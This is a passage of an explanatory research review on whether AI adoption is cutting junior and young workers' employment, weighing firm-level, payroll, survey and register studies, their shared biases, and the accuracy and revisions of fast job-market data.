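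Three cents of AI spending may not have replaced a dollar of freelance work, since a business may end a project for other reasons or give the work to its own staff. Stevens also identified the businesses most reliant on freelancers by their spending in a single quarter of 2022, and unusually high spending tends to fall back anyway. Their freelance spending had been significantly higher in late 2021, so it may already have been falling. Any effect of AI should reach freelancers early because they are easier to drop than employees, but they aren't necessarily beginners, so the result is weak evidence of how many graduates a firm will hire.

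### Looking for an outside push towards AI

Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, some researchers look for an instrument, something that makes certain firms more likely to adopt it but affects their hiring in no other way. The estimate then applies to the firms that adopted AI because of the instrument, which economists call compliers.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* covers AI from 2010 to 2023, most of which came before chatbots. It reports that demand fell for tasks more exposed to AI, but that workers suffered less when only a few of their tasks were exposed, because they could shift their effort to the others. By that logic, a beginner whose job consists mostly of exposed tasks has few other tasks to shift to.

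*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studies firms that adopted the programming tool GitHub Copilot. Among compliers (firms that adopted because of the factor the study uses to isolate Copilot's effect), quarterly hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Junior employment would fall by much less. If 30% of junior engineers leave each year and hiring had been replacing them, a 40% cut in hiring would shrink the group by 12% in the first year.

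Some of those juniors may have gone into other technical jobs at the same firms. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into roles that involve a lot of coding, and the estimates imply that adoption lowers this to 52%. If firms had cut coding hires by 40% and changed nothing else, the share would have dropped only to about 61%. So they either cut coding hires by more than 40% or hired more juniors for other technical work.

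*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) extended the approach to 41 countries. Chandar co-authored the Stanford payroll study, and Klein Teeselink carried out the main British one. They used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records, and identified adopters from advertisements for work involving generative AI. They then compared foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates of other companies. A Brazilian affiliate has less influence over its parent company's decision to adopt AI, so conditions in Brazil are less likely to explain both the adoption and the affiliate's hiring.

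Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that at AI adopters' affiliates, senior employment rose by 6.7%, junior employment fell by 3%, and the junior share of staff fell by 1.9 percentage points. The shift appeared in countries as different as Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, and junior losses were somewhat larger in richer, more digitised economies.

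Suppose an affiliate starts with 30 juniors and 70 seniors. After these changes it has about 29 juniors and 75 seniors, so the junior share drops from 30% to 28%. About two thirds of that drop comes from the extra seniors. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also attribute the falling share mainly to senior growth. For beginners looking for work, this is a much milder result than Hosseini and Lichtinger's 9%, because the junior share can fall without an equal fall in junior jobs. The design can still mislead if a parent company changes its staffing worldwide for another reason at the same time, for example by moving experienced work to cheaper countries.

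### Which way the errors run

The table shows a hypothetical case in which AI actually cuts junior employment by 10% at firms that use it. Each row changes one condition, and the last column gives the effect a researcher would measure, in percentage points.

| Condition | Adopters | Comparison firms | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Adopters were growing 6 points faster anyway | −4 | 0 | −4 |
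| Adopters were in a slump that cost them 6 points | −16 | 0 | −16 |
| 40% of the comparison firms also use AI | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Adopters made 4 points of the cut before the recorded date | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Comparison firms cut 3 points because they expect AI | −10 | −3 | −7 |
| Adopters win customers from rivals, which moves 3 points | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Comparison firms hire beginners whom adopters turned away | −10 | +3 | −13 |

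Differences between firms that exist before adoption can bias the estimate in either direction. Fast-growing start-ups among the adopters can hide a fall in junior jobs or make it look like a rise, as probably happened among Ramp's heavy spenders. Technology firms that over-hired in 2021 can exaggerate a fall or make one appear where AI caused none, and many of Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are large and technical. They tested whether junior employment reacts more to surprise changes in interest rates at adopters than at other firms, and found no evidence that it does. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain their result, but the test does not rule out other differences between adopters and non-adopters.

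Poor measurement usually makes the effect look smaller, because firms that use AI end up in the comparison group. The share of firms counted as adopters varies widely with the method. In the résumé data, 3.7% of firms had advertised for an integrator by March 2025. Kharazian and colleagues report that in a US Census Bureau survey covering the following winter, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. If unrecorded AI use also reduces junior hiring, the true effect is larger than 9%. But the errors may not be random, because firms that recruit an integrator may also be reorganising in other ways. The estimate would then include the effects of that reorganisation.

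Cuts to junior hiring made in anticipation of AI shrink the estimate if they come before the recorded adoption date, or if non-adopters make them too. The decline Hosseini and Lichtinger find began in early 2023, before many of their adopters had advertised for an AI integrator. They suggest that managers were anticipating AI, since slowing recruitment now costs less than dismissing people later, but they cannot test this with their data. If they are right, the 9% estimate overstates what AI could do at the time, and hiring could recover if managers expected too much of it.

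Surveys of executives are a rough check on such intentions. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. But if juniors make up a tenth of staff and bear the whole cut, their numbers would fall by 7%.

Executives also tend to expect AI to cut jobs sooner than it does. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next year's survey, 14% said it had.

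Competition can also bias the comparison between adopters and other firms in either direction. If AI lets an insurer lower its prices and take customers from its rivals, the rivals hire fewer beginners, and the comparison understates the fall in junior hiring across the industry. If the rivals instead recruit the graduates the adopter turned away, the comparison overstates it. Like the 19% in ADP's records, the result is a gap between two groups, not a count of lost jobs. Economists call this limitation the missing intercept problem.

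Even so, a 9% fall in junior jobs at Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters would be far too small to produce a shortfall like the one in ADP's records unless other firms cut back too. The adopters have 16% of all jobs. If they have the same share of junior jobs, the fall removes roughly 1.4% of junior jobs in the economy. In Denmark, employment in AI-exposed industries fell, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the fall to firms' adoption of AI. The rest could reflect losses at adopters' rivals or AI use that the survey missed, but it could equally come from causes unrelated to AI.

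## How much does agreement among the studies prove?

Firm-level studies disagree about whether AI reduces junior hiring, so the case that it does rests largely on agreement among other kinds of study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the early evidence on employment "mixed", citing Danish and US studies that found no link between AI and total employment, and US and British studies that found losses among junior workers. These results are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are too small a group for their losses to show up in total employment. Most studies of young or junior workers find a decline. Whether that agreement points to AI as the cause depends on whether the studies could all share the same error.

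### The argument from agreement

Studies using ADP payroll records, Census Bureau job records, online résumés, French employment contracts and Swedish population registers have found young people losing ground in jobs exposed to AI. These sources have different faults. ADP's records cover only its clients, the Census Bureau records don't include occupations, and online résumés omit people without a profile. A fault in one source could not have produced the same result in the others.

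The findings from different countries also agree in detail. Young or junior workers lost ground while older ones mostly did not, and the losses were larger in jobs more exposed to AI and came mainly from reduced hiring. The US tax change on developers' salaries cannot explain French hiring, and Sweden's "last in, first out" rules cannot explain American payrolls. AI reached all these countries at about the same time, so it could explain every result. A rival explanation would need either a separate cause for each country or another cause that all of them shared.

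The table sets out the main studies, including those that found no effect. "2023 ratings" means the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

| Study | Data | Measure of AI | Outcome | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls | 2023 ratings | Employment, ages 22–25 | Down | Much smaller gap in national survey |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | QWI | Exposure by industry | Employment and hires, ages 22–24 | Down | No occupations |
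| Massenkoff and McCrory | CPS | Claude use | Job starts, ages 22–25 | Down | Very small counts |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Revelio résumés | Ads for AI integrators | Junior employment | Down | Adopters mostly large |
| Klein Teeselink | Revelio résumés, UK | Exposure of firm's staff | Junior posts | Down | Possible slump in London |
| Bagnoli and colleagues | Revelio résumés, US and EU | News-based score | Junior employment | Down | Score chosen because it fitted |
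| Bergeaud and colleagues | French contract records | Score from French task lists | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Down | Departures fell too |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Swedish registers | Exposure by occupation | Employment, ages 22–25 | Down | "Last in, first out" rules |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish pay records | Firms' reported AI use | Employment in exposed jobs | Down | Main results not split by age |
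| Lambert and Schindler | Revelio résumés, job ads | 2023 ratings | Junior share of hires | Down, linked to remote work | Seniority inferred from job titles |
| Frank and colleagues | Benefit claims, Revelio résumés | 2023 ratings | Unemployment risk, first jobs | Worse, from before ChatGPT | Claims miss first-time jobseekers |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Job ads | 2023 ratings | Vacancies | Down, from before ChatGPT | Ads are not hires |
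| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish registers | Employers' encouragement | Early-career employment | No difference by adoption | Ends in 2024 |
| Kauhanen and colleagues | Finnish registers | Exposure by occupation | Employment and wages | No clear gap | Ends two years after ChatGPT |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian hiring data | Exposure by occupation | Youth hiring | Down in less exposed jobs too | Rapid population growth |
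| Fairlie and Wu | CPS | Summer 2026 against earlier summers | Graduate unemployment | No clear change | Would miss a slow decline |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Ramp payments, Revelio résumés | Spending on AI | Entry-level employment | Up at heavy spenders | Fast-growing start-ups |

Nine of the seventeen studies link a decline to AI exposure or adoption. Three find a decline but date it earlier or link it to something else, and five find no clear effect or a rise. This count treats each study as independent evidence, but many of the studies are not independent of one another.

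### What the studies share

Payroll and Census records measure the same job market separately, so their agreement is strong evidence that young people's employment in AI-exposed industries fell. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because both sources would show the same decline if employers had cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

Many studies also use the same exposure ratings. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes Hosseini and Lichtinger's study as validating the Stanford result, although both studies use the 2023 ratings. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main comparison, between firms that advertised for AI integrators and firms that did not, doesn't depend on those ratings, but their finding that juniors lost most in exposed occupations does.

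Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure scores. With each one, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13%. Three of the five scores come from one team and Brynjolfsson helped to create a fourth, but two of the five predate ChatGPT, so nobody could have fitted them to later events. The agreement makes it unlikely that GPT-4's mistakes in rating tasks produced the result. It does little to rule out a slump in office work as the cause, because scores of this kind generally rank office work as highly exposed.

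Scores based on AI use also depend on whose use is measured. When Yin and Ogut reweighted Claude data to match the US workforce, the estimated employment effect shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they reweighted data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the effect shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. Studies that rely on Claude data may therefore agree partly because they share Claude's unusual mix of users, and collecting more conversations from the same users would not fix this.

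Almost all the studies that compare occupations treat ChatGPT's release as the arrival of AI. Frank and colleagues call the release a "faulty natural experiment" because AI was improving steadily before and after it and interest rates were already rising. Any study that splits its data at that date has the same problem.

Six studies in the table use résumés from Revelio Labs. Chandar cited two of them, by Hosseini and Lichtinger and by Klein Teeselink, as support for the payroll findings. These two are independent of ADP's records, but any errors in the Revelio data could affect both. If young people are slow to add new jobs to their profiles, for example, recent junior hiring will look too weak in both. Still, the six studies reach conflicting conclusions, so using the same data does not guarantee the same result.

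The overlap among authors matters less, because researchers with shared ties have reached different conclusions. Chandar co-wrote the Stanford study and worked with Klein Teeselink on a study of affiliates in 41 countries, but also found little effect on workers overall in CPS data. Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs co-wrote both the study by Frank and colleagues and the one that found more junior jobs at firms spending heavily on AI. Frank and two co-authors are affiliated with the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs, but their paper casts doubt on AI as the cause.

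Studies that find no effect share data too, since most of the US ones use the same small sample, the CPS. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large an effect on workers of all ages such studies could have missed. US workers report using generative AI for about 4% to 6% of their hours, and each hour of use saves a little over 20 minutes. If employers cut jobs to match all the time saved, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working hours spent using AI.

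Meng and Chen then re-estimated two published CPS comparisons and found the data compatible with a fall of up to 0.39% in one and 0.45% in the other. Neither comparison can therefore rule out that employers had already turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts. The calculation assumes that the time people spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score, which nobody has confirmed. But it suggests that several null results from the CPS provide much less evidence against an AI effect than their number implies.

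### Four studies, or one study four times?

Chandar recommends judging this evidence "as a Bayesian". That means multiplying the initial odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Chandar had expected AI to have at most a minimal effect on jobs, but changed that view for young workers after seeing the payroll results.

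Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is the main cause of the decline, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a study has a 90% chance of finding a decline if AI is the main cause, and a 30% chance if it isn't, because other things can hurt office jobs. The likelihood ratio is then 90 ÷ 30 = 3. Four such studies all find a decline.

If the studies go wrong independently, the chance that all four find a decline when AI is not the cause is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. When AI is the cause, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The result is 81 times as likely in the second case, so the odds that AI is the cause become 81 to 4.

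Now suppose that a slump in office work that misled one study would mislead all four. The chance that all four find a decline when AI is not the cause is then still 30%. If they also all find the decline or all miss it when AI is the cause, the ratio stays at 3 and the odds become only 3 to 4.

| How the four studies can go wrong | Odds multiplied by | Chance that AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each in its own way | 81 | 95% |
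| In two pairs, each pair sharing one bias | 9 | 69% |
| All through one shared bias | 3 | 43% |

A hundred more studies with the shared bias would leave the chance at 43%, but one study with a separate bias and the same likelihood ratio would raise it to 69%. The studies in the table probably fall between these two cases. They cover different countries and employers, but in many of them the end of the pandemic boom, or a lasting move to remote work, would look like an effect of AI.

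### How often the pattern appears without AI

The 30% in the example is a guess, but earlier downturns offer some guidance. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a separate paper by Meng and Chen (2026), uses the QWI to measure how far employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell relative to that in other industries, then subtracts the same gap among 35- to 44-year-olds. On this measure, young workers' relative loss was about 16% by the end of 2025, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–09 recession, both long before generative AI existed.

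The pattern is unusual outside recessions. The measure mostly stayed between −8% and +9% across 30 overlapping three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession. Total US employment kept growing after 2022, so a loss of 16% is harder to explain unless something hurt these industries in particular. In the earlier downturns, employment of 35- to 44-year-olds in the exposed industries fell by about 7%. This time it rose by about 2%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

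Meng and Chen also tested whether exposure or just the type of industry mattered. They shuffled the exposure labels among industries 999 times and measured the gap each time. A gap as large as the real one appeared about 0.2% of the time when they shuffled labels across the whole economy. It appeared 12% of the time when they shuffled labels only within broad sectors, so that a finance industry could swap only with another finance industry. The evidence is therefore strong that some sectors did worse, but much weaker that the more exposed industries within a sector did worse. Meng and Chen designed these exploratory tests after seeing their main results.

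If the pattern had a 60% chance of appearing without AI instead of 30%, each study's likelihood ratio would drop from 3 to 1.5. Even four fully independent studies would then multiply the odds by only about 5.

### Which agreements count most

Agreement between studies is the strongest evidence when the studies are likely to be wrong in different ways. Comparing such studies is called triangulation, and it works best when their likely errors run in opposite directions. If one method tends to exaggerate a fall in hiring, another tends to hide it, and both find a fall, the fall is probably real.

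The payroll study and Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of adopters come closest to this standard on cause. A slump in office work could distort the payroll study's results, but it should hurt adopters and similar non-adopters alike. Adopters may differ from other firms, but this matters less for the payroll study, which compares occupations. Pandemic over-hiring by large firms could still distort both studies' results if those firms were also more likely to recruit AI specialists. This is less of a worry for the payroll study, because its gap shrinks only a little when technology firms are excluded.

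The payroll study and the Swedish study agree, which makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from ADP's choice of clients or from US policy. But both compare jobs more exposed to AI with jobs less exposed, so remote work or a general turn away from junior office staff could produce the result in both countries.

Other pairs add little evidence because they share data, methods or measures. Hosseini and Lichtinger's US result and Klein Teeselink's British one use the same collection of résumés. Bagnoli and colleagues' matching results for the US and the EU rely on one method and partly on the same multinationals. Mouchel and colleagues note that the Claude-based score and the 2023 ratings overlap by design.

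Agreement between different kinds of data is also good evidence for one of the sceptics' points, that the decline began before ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues used benefit claims, Iscenko and Curto Millet used job advertisements, and both found work exposed to AI weakening from early 2022. The two sources are unlikely to share an error about timing, because benefit claims miss people looking for a first job, while advertisements can exaggerate changes in hiring. AI could still have added to the decline later.

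Two studies have designs that tend to hide a fall in junior jobs. The heavy spenders in Ramp's data were growing quickly, and many Danish workers used chatbots without their employer's encouragement. A fall in either study would therefore have been especially strong support for the AI explanation, but neither found one. The Danish result is harder to dismiss than Ramp's.

The test that best separates the effect of AI from a slump in office work still has only one good source, ADP's records. They show that young workers lost ground in jobs where people delegate tasks to AI, but not in jobs where people use it as an assistant. Meng and Chen made a similar comparison in the CPS and found a difference in the same direction, but it was not distinguishable from zero and depended on how they treated earlier trends.

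### What gets studied and noticed

Studies can also agree because researchers ask the same questions. Jed Kolko, the economist who wrote the Brookings review, calls this "streetlamp bias": researchers favor questions that have good data and established methods, and neglect others. Government and payroll data record occupations, and exposure scores rank them by exposure to AI, so many teams have compared occupations. Kolko notes that researchers have paid much less attention to how AI affects job searches, people's willingness to work, or the creation of new kinds of work. If AI is creating junior jobs in new fields, comparisons of existing occupations will mostly miss them.

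Kolko also warns of a "narrator's bias", meaning that researchers' and journalists' worries about their own work may affect how they interpret the evidence. Language models can do parts of that work, whereas automation a decade ago seemed to threaten mainly routine work in factories and offices.

Selective attention can make a weak result look strong. If 20 teams test for an effect that does not exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find an effect. Readers who hear only about that team will be misled. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the payroll result, because the gap is about five times its standard error. Null results on this subject also reach the public. Fairlie and Wu introduce their null result by citing four studies that found sizeable declines and four that found limited effects or other explanations.

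News coverage is less careful about causes. In the Fortune article *‘It’s not going away’*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that AI is "eliminating the on-ramp" to careers, a causal claim that the Stanford researchers do not make. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that headlines and business reports amplify fears about entry-level jobs. Ten such articles may all describe the same study.

Researchers also choose which of their own results to emphasise. Early versions of the Stanford study led with an estimate that compared workers within the same firm. The August 2026 version leads with the simpler 19% shortfall, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer because it requires no modelling choices. Only the 19% appears in the abstract, though the paper also reports the within-firm estimate, which is now about 7% for the most exposed quintile.

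### Who gains from each answer

Some of the best data belong to organisations with a stake in the answer, but their interests are mixed. A company that sells AI gains if customers believe AI can do junior employees' work, but loses if the public blames AI for unemployment. Fairlie and Wu quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Anthropic's economists found little effect on unemployment, Google's economists blame interest rates, and Microsoft helped to fund the work of Frank and colleagues. These ties are a reason to check the work, but they do not show in which direction it might be wrong.

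Kolko points out that a chief executive looks better blaming a hiring freeze on AI than admitting to over-hiring after the pandemic. Critics call this "AI washing". It makes company announcements and surveys of executives unreliable evidence, but it cannot affect payroll or Census records, which count workers without recording why they were hired.

Ramp's study shows how a finding can lose its caveats when it is publicized. Ramp has a reason to like results that favour AI spending, because its customers pay for AI through its cards and software. In *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a letter announcing the study, Kharazian described earlier research as partly "self-interested punditry" and advised business owners who had seen no gains from AI to "keep at it". He acknowledged that adopters were already growing faster than other firms, but the letter's title omits that light spenders,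 who made up most of the adopters, showed no clear change. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, then cited the study as a rebuttal of the "scare story" about entry-level jobs.

ADP and the Stanford lab named their monthly dashboard after the original finding, so both have a reason to want the finding to last. Brynjolfsson also has a public ten-year bet with the economist Robert Gordon that productivity will grow strongly, which gives him a personal stake in AI having large effects.

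Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on ADP's private records, but they can check whether researchers without a commercial stake find the same pattern. Economists at the US Census Bureau, the Dallas Fed and the central banks of France and Denmark all found weaker hiring or employment in jobs exposed to AI. Statistics Canada and researchers in Finland, who also had no commercial stake, found no clear effect of AI. Commercial interests therefore cannot explain the decline, or most of the disagreement about its cause.

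## How accurate are fast signals about jobs?

The US government compiles a nearly complete count of jobs, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), from the unemployment insurance records that almost every employer files. The count comes out five or six months after the end of each quarter and does not include workers' ages or occupations. Anyone who wants to know this month whether firms are hiring fewer beginners has to use a faster but less complete source, such as payroll records or a survey. Those sources can be wrong because of noise or bias, and collecting more data reduces only the noise.

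### Noise and bias

Noise is random error. If a survey happens to reach too few young clerks in March, it may well reach too many in April, and the errors partly cancel. Bias is error that keeps the same direction. If a payroll company's clients grow faster than other firms in March, they probably do in April too. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth:

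mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the square of the typical size of the noise. Averaging several months of independent data divides the variance by the number of months but does not change the bias.

Suppose the true shortfall in young people's employment in exposed jobs is 10%. Payroll records overstate it by 4 points every month and add noise of about 6 points. A household survey has no bias but noise of about 12 points. The table shows each source's typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

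| Months averaged | Payroll records | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 48 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The payroll records are more accurate than the survey for the first six months, but less accurate after that. Collecting more payroll data never brings the error below 4 points. The usual margin of error would not reveal this, because it measures only noise. After four years, the payroll estimate would be about 14%, plus or minus 1.7 points, when the true figure was still 10%. Averaging also delays the signal, because if the shortfall is growing, a four-year average reflects its size about two years earlier.

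### What another year of data changed

The August 2026 revision of the Stanford study added eleven months of payroll records to the first version. The sample includes some 340,000 young workers, so noise from small numbers was never the study's main problem. The standard error of 3.6 points on the 17.9-point gap reflects how much the 600 or so occupations differ from one another, and another year of records does not increase the number of occupations.

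Extra months of data help surveys more, but their estimates still become precise slowly. Massenkoff and McCrory found a 14% fall in young people's job starts that was barely significant, which implies a standard error of about 7 points. Another year of data would add about a third to the months since ChatGPT's release but reduce the standard error only to about 6 points.

More months of data help with bias only if the source of the bias changes. The gap in ADP's records kept widening after interest rates came down and Congress restored the tax deduction for developers' salaries, so high rates and the lost deduction are weaker explanations than they were in August 2025. Other doubts have not shrunk. The most exposed jobs are still mostly office jobs, many are still held by graduates who can work from home, and the firms in the main sample are still long-standing ADP clients. The worry about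 ADP's clients has grown, because the researchers have since found a much smaller gap in the ACS.

### How the Stanford estimate changed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have changed their headline figure twice.

| Version | Data to | Measure | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within the same firm | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within the same firm | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Kept-pace shortfall | 19% |

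The headline figures climb steadily, but the last one uses a different measure, the kept-pace shortfall. That shortfall was 15% in the July 2025 data and has since risen 4 points. The paper assigns the 15% to the July 2025 "data vintage", which usually means the data as they stood at the time. If so, part of the rise may come from the researchers' later decision to fill in missing job titles. The gap also grew when they processed every month in the same way, so the widening does not depend on that decision.

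The estimate went down on the original within-firm measure. The table shows the change in young people's employment relative to the least exposed quintile, in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real difference. The 2025 filters kept only firms with at least ten workers in the age group every month and enough staff in each exposure quintile.

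| Data and filters | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release, 2025 filters | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| Data to June 2026, 2025 filters | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| Data to June 2026, minimal filters | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The estimate for the most exposed quintile halved, although nearly a year of further divergence should have made it larger. The researchers had improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores and had filled in missing titles, so some workers changed quintiles or entered the sample. A standard error shows how much chance could move an estimate while the method stays the same, so it does not cover choices like these.

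The early headlines also slightly overstated the within-firm result. The November 2025 version estimates a decline of 15 log points, or about 14%. The 16% in its abstract appears to be how far the less exposed jobs stood above the exposed ones.

The direction of the result and the age pattern, with small or no gaps among older workers, have been the same in every version. The estimate for the fourth quintile has barely changed. The overall size of the result has changed a lot, and so have two findings that bear on the cause. The November 2025 version reported that AI exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models were in wide use, even during the pandemic. The 2026 version finds that it did, because employment in exposed jobs rose relative to other jobs during the pandemic boom and then lost that gain. The earlier version also found a gap up to age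 40 in occupations with few graduates, but the later one finds it only up to age 30.

Fast publication also lets simple mistakes through. Anthropic published Massenkoff and McCrory's report on 5 March 2026 and, according to TechInformed, corrected it three days later because the chart of young people's job starts had the labels for exposed and unexposed occupations swapped.

### Official figures change too

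The monthly US payroll count is itself a fast signal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, and once a year it adjusts the results to match the tax records behind the QCEW. The Bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports that the adjustment for March 2025 removed 862,000 jobs, or 0.5% of the total. Over the previous ten years, the adjustments averaged 0.2% and never exceeded 0.3%.

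An error of 0.5% matters because the monthly count is meant to measure growth. Private employers had appeared to add about 1.5 million jobs, or 1.1%, in the year to March 2025, according to figures in the Pew Research Center's *How ADP employment data compares with official BLS jobs reports* (2025). The 862,000 jobs removed from the total, which also includes government staff, equal more than half of that growth.

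A bigger sample would not have prevented this, since the survey already covers about 41 million people, or 26% of all jobs by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), which first put the error at 911,000, blamed response and nonresponse error. Some employers gave the survey higher numbers than they gave the tax authorities, and those that did not answer had fewer staff than comparable employers that did. Both are biases. The share of selected employers that agree to take part has meanwhile fallen from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024, according to Brynjolfsson, in *How representative is ADP employment data?*

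The errors also look partly systematic over time. Sheehan (2026), in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*, notes a strong tendency for the adjustments to lower the count, by 598,000 jobs for 2024 and by 898,000 for 2025 after seasonal adjustment. The latest adjustment is much smaller, at 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). The final figure is due in February 2027.

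Estimates for smaller groups have larger errors. For March 2026 the average revision across the states was zero, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered North Dakota's count by 1.2% and raised Iowa's by 1.0%. Young workers in one exposure quintile are a much narrower group than a state's population. The payroll count also estimates jobs at new firms from past patterns of openings and closures, which can make first estimates less accurate in rapid downturns and upturns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. ADP's main panel has a similar weakness because it leaves out new firms.

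These payroll errors are tiny beside a 19% shortfall, but the revised ACS weights for 2024 show that errors can be large in a narrow group. Among young full-time staff in the least exposed jobs in education, health and public administration, the number of respondents rose by 5% between 2022 and 2024, while the weighted estimate of employment fell by 12%. Without the weights, the overall gap between the most and least exposed young workers roughly doubles, so the size of the gap remains uncertain even in the slower official data.

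### How well ADP tracks the official count

ADP publishes its own monthly estimate of private employment, the National Employment Report. The Pew Research Center compared it with the official private payroll count from 2010 to August 2025 and found an R² of 0.98, meaning that one series accounts for 98% of the variation in the other. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both series rise for most of the period, as almost any two measures of a growing economy would, and ADP adjusts its estimate to the QCEW every year.

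ADP's data agree well with official payroll figures over several years, but less closely from month to month. The Economic Policy Institute's *Payroll employment predicted from ADP tracks actual payroll employment* reports an R² of only 0.58 for monthly changes. The CME Group's *Are Private and Government Jobs Data on the Same Page?* (2026) finds that, excluding April to June 2020, the official monthly change exceeded ADP's by just 19,000 on average, but the difference had a standard deviation of 228,000. A single month from ADP is therefore a poor guide to the official figure.

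The largest miss came in April 2020, when the job market changed fastest. The official count of private jobs fell by 19.6 million that month, and ADP's fell by 6.1 million. ADP's report relies mainly on the number of people listed on a payroll, whether or not they are paid, and many firms kept unpaid staff listed during the lockdowns. The Stanford study avoids this problem because it counts only workers with positive earnings.

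ADP has sometimes done better than the official count. Brynjolfsson reports that in the first half of 2025, the government's monthly revisions removed 488,000 jobs from its first estimates, while ADP's revisions came to a net 2,000. After those revisions, the official total was within 14,000 of ADP's. Brynjolfsson helps to produce ADP's report and six months is a short test, but Federal Reserve economists had earlier reached a compatible conclusion. In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2019) built their own index from ADP's records and found that the best estimate of job growth gave that index and the official survey about equal weight.

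This good record is for ADP's adjusted series. ADP's clients are more resilient and grow faster than other employers, so the company corrects their growth rates to match the QCEW by industry, size and location (Richardson and Decker, 2026, *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report*). The Stanford study uses ADP's records without that correction. Its main panel grew about twice as fast as official payrolls between November 2022 and June 2026, while the version that lets firms enter and leave shrank by 3.7%.

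How much this affects the 19% shortfall depends on which jobs have the excess growth. The shortfall compares young people's employment in exposed jobs, at 0.89 of its November 2022 level, with 1.10 in other jobs. If both figures are 3 points too high, the corrected shortfall is about 20% (1 − 0.86 ÷ 1.07), so it barely changes. If only the figure for less exposed jobs is too high, the shortfall is 17% with a 3-point error and 11% with a 10-point error. The comparison with the ACS suggests that the error is mainly in the less exposed jobs, because the two sources disagree mostly about the least exposed ones.

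### Earlier warnings about jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory open their report with an earlier warning about US jobs. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder ranked jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad, and identified roughly a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate. Like an AI exposure score, the ranking measured what could happen to a job and gave little indication of whether firms would find the move worthwhile.

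The automation forecasts of the 2010s followed a similar course. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9%, because they looked at individual workers' tasks and found that people in the same occupation do quite different things. Private US employment grew by about 22 million, or 19%, between January 2013 and January 2025. This growth does not test the forecast directly, because total employment can rise while vulnerable occupations shrink, but the US has not lost jobs on the scale that many readers inferred from the 47%.

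Official forecasts for single occupations have done only a little better. Massenkoff and McCrory note that these forecasts usually got the direction right but added little beyond extending past growth in a straight line. That weakens one check on their own measure of how much of an occupation's work Claude covers. The government's projected growth for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of coverage, which they count as some validation of the measure.

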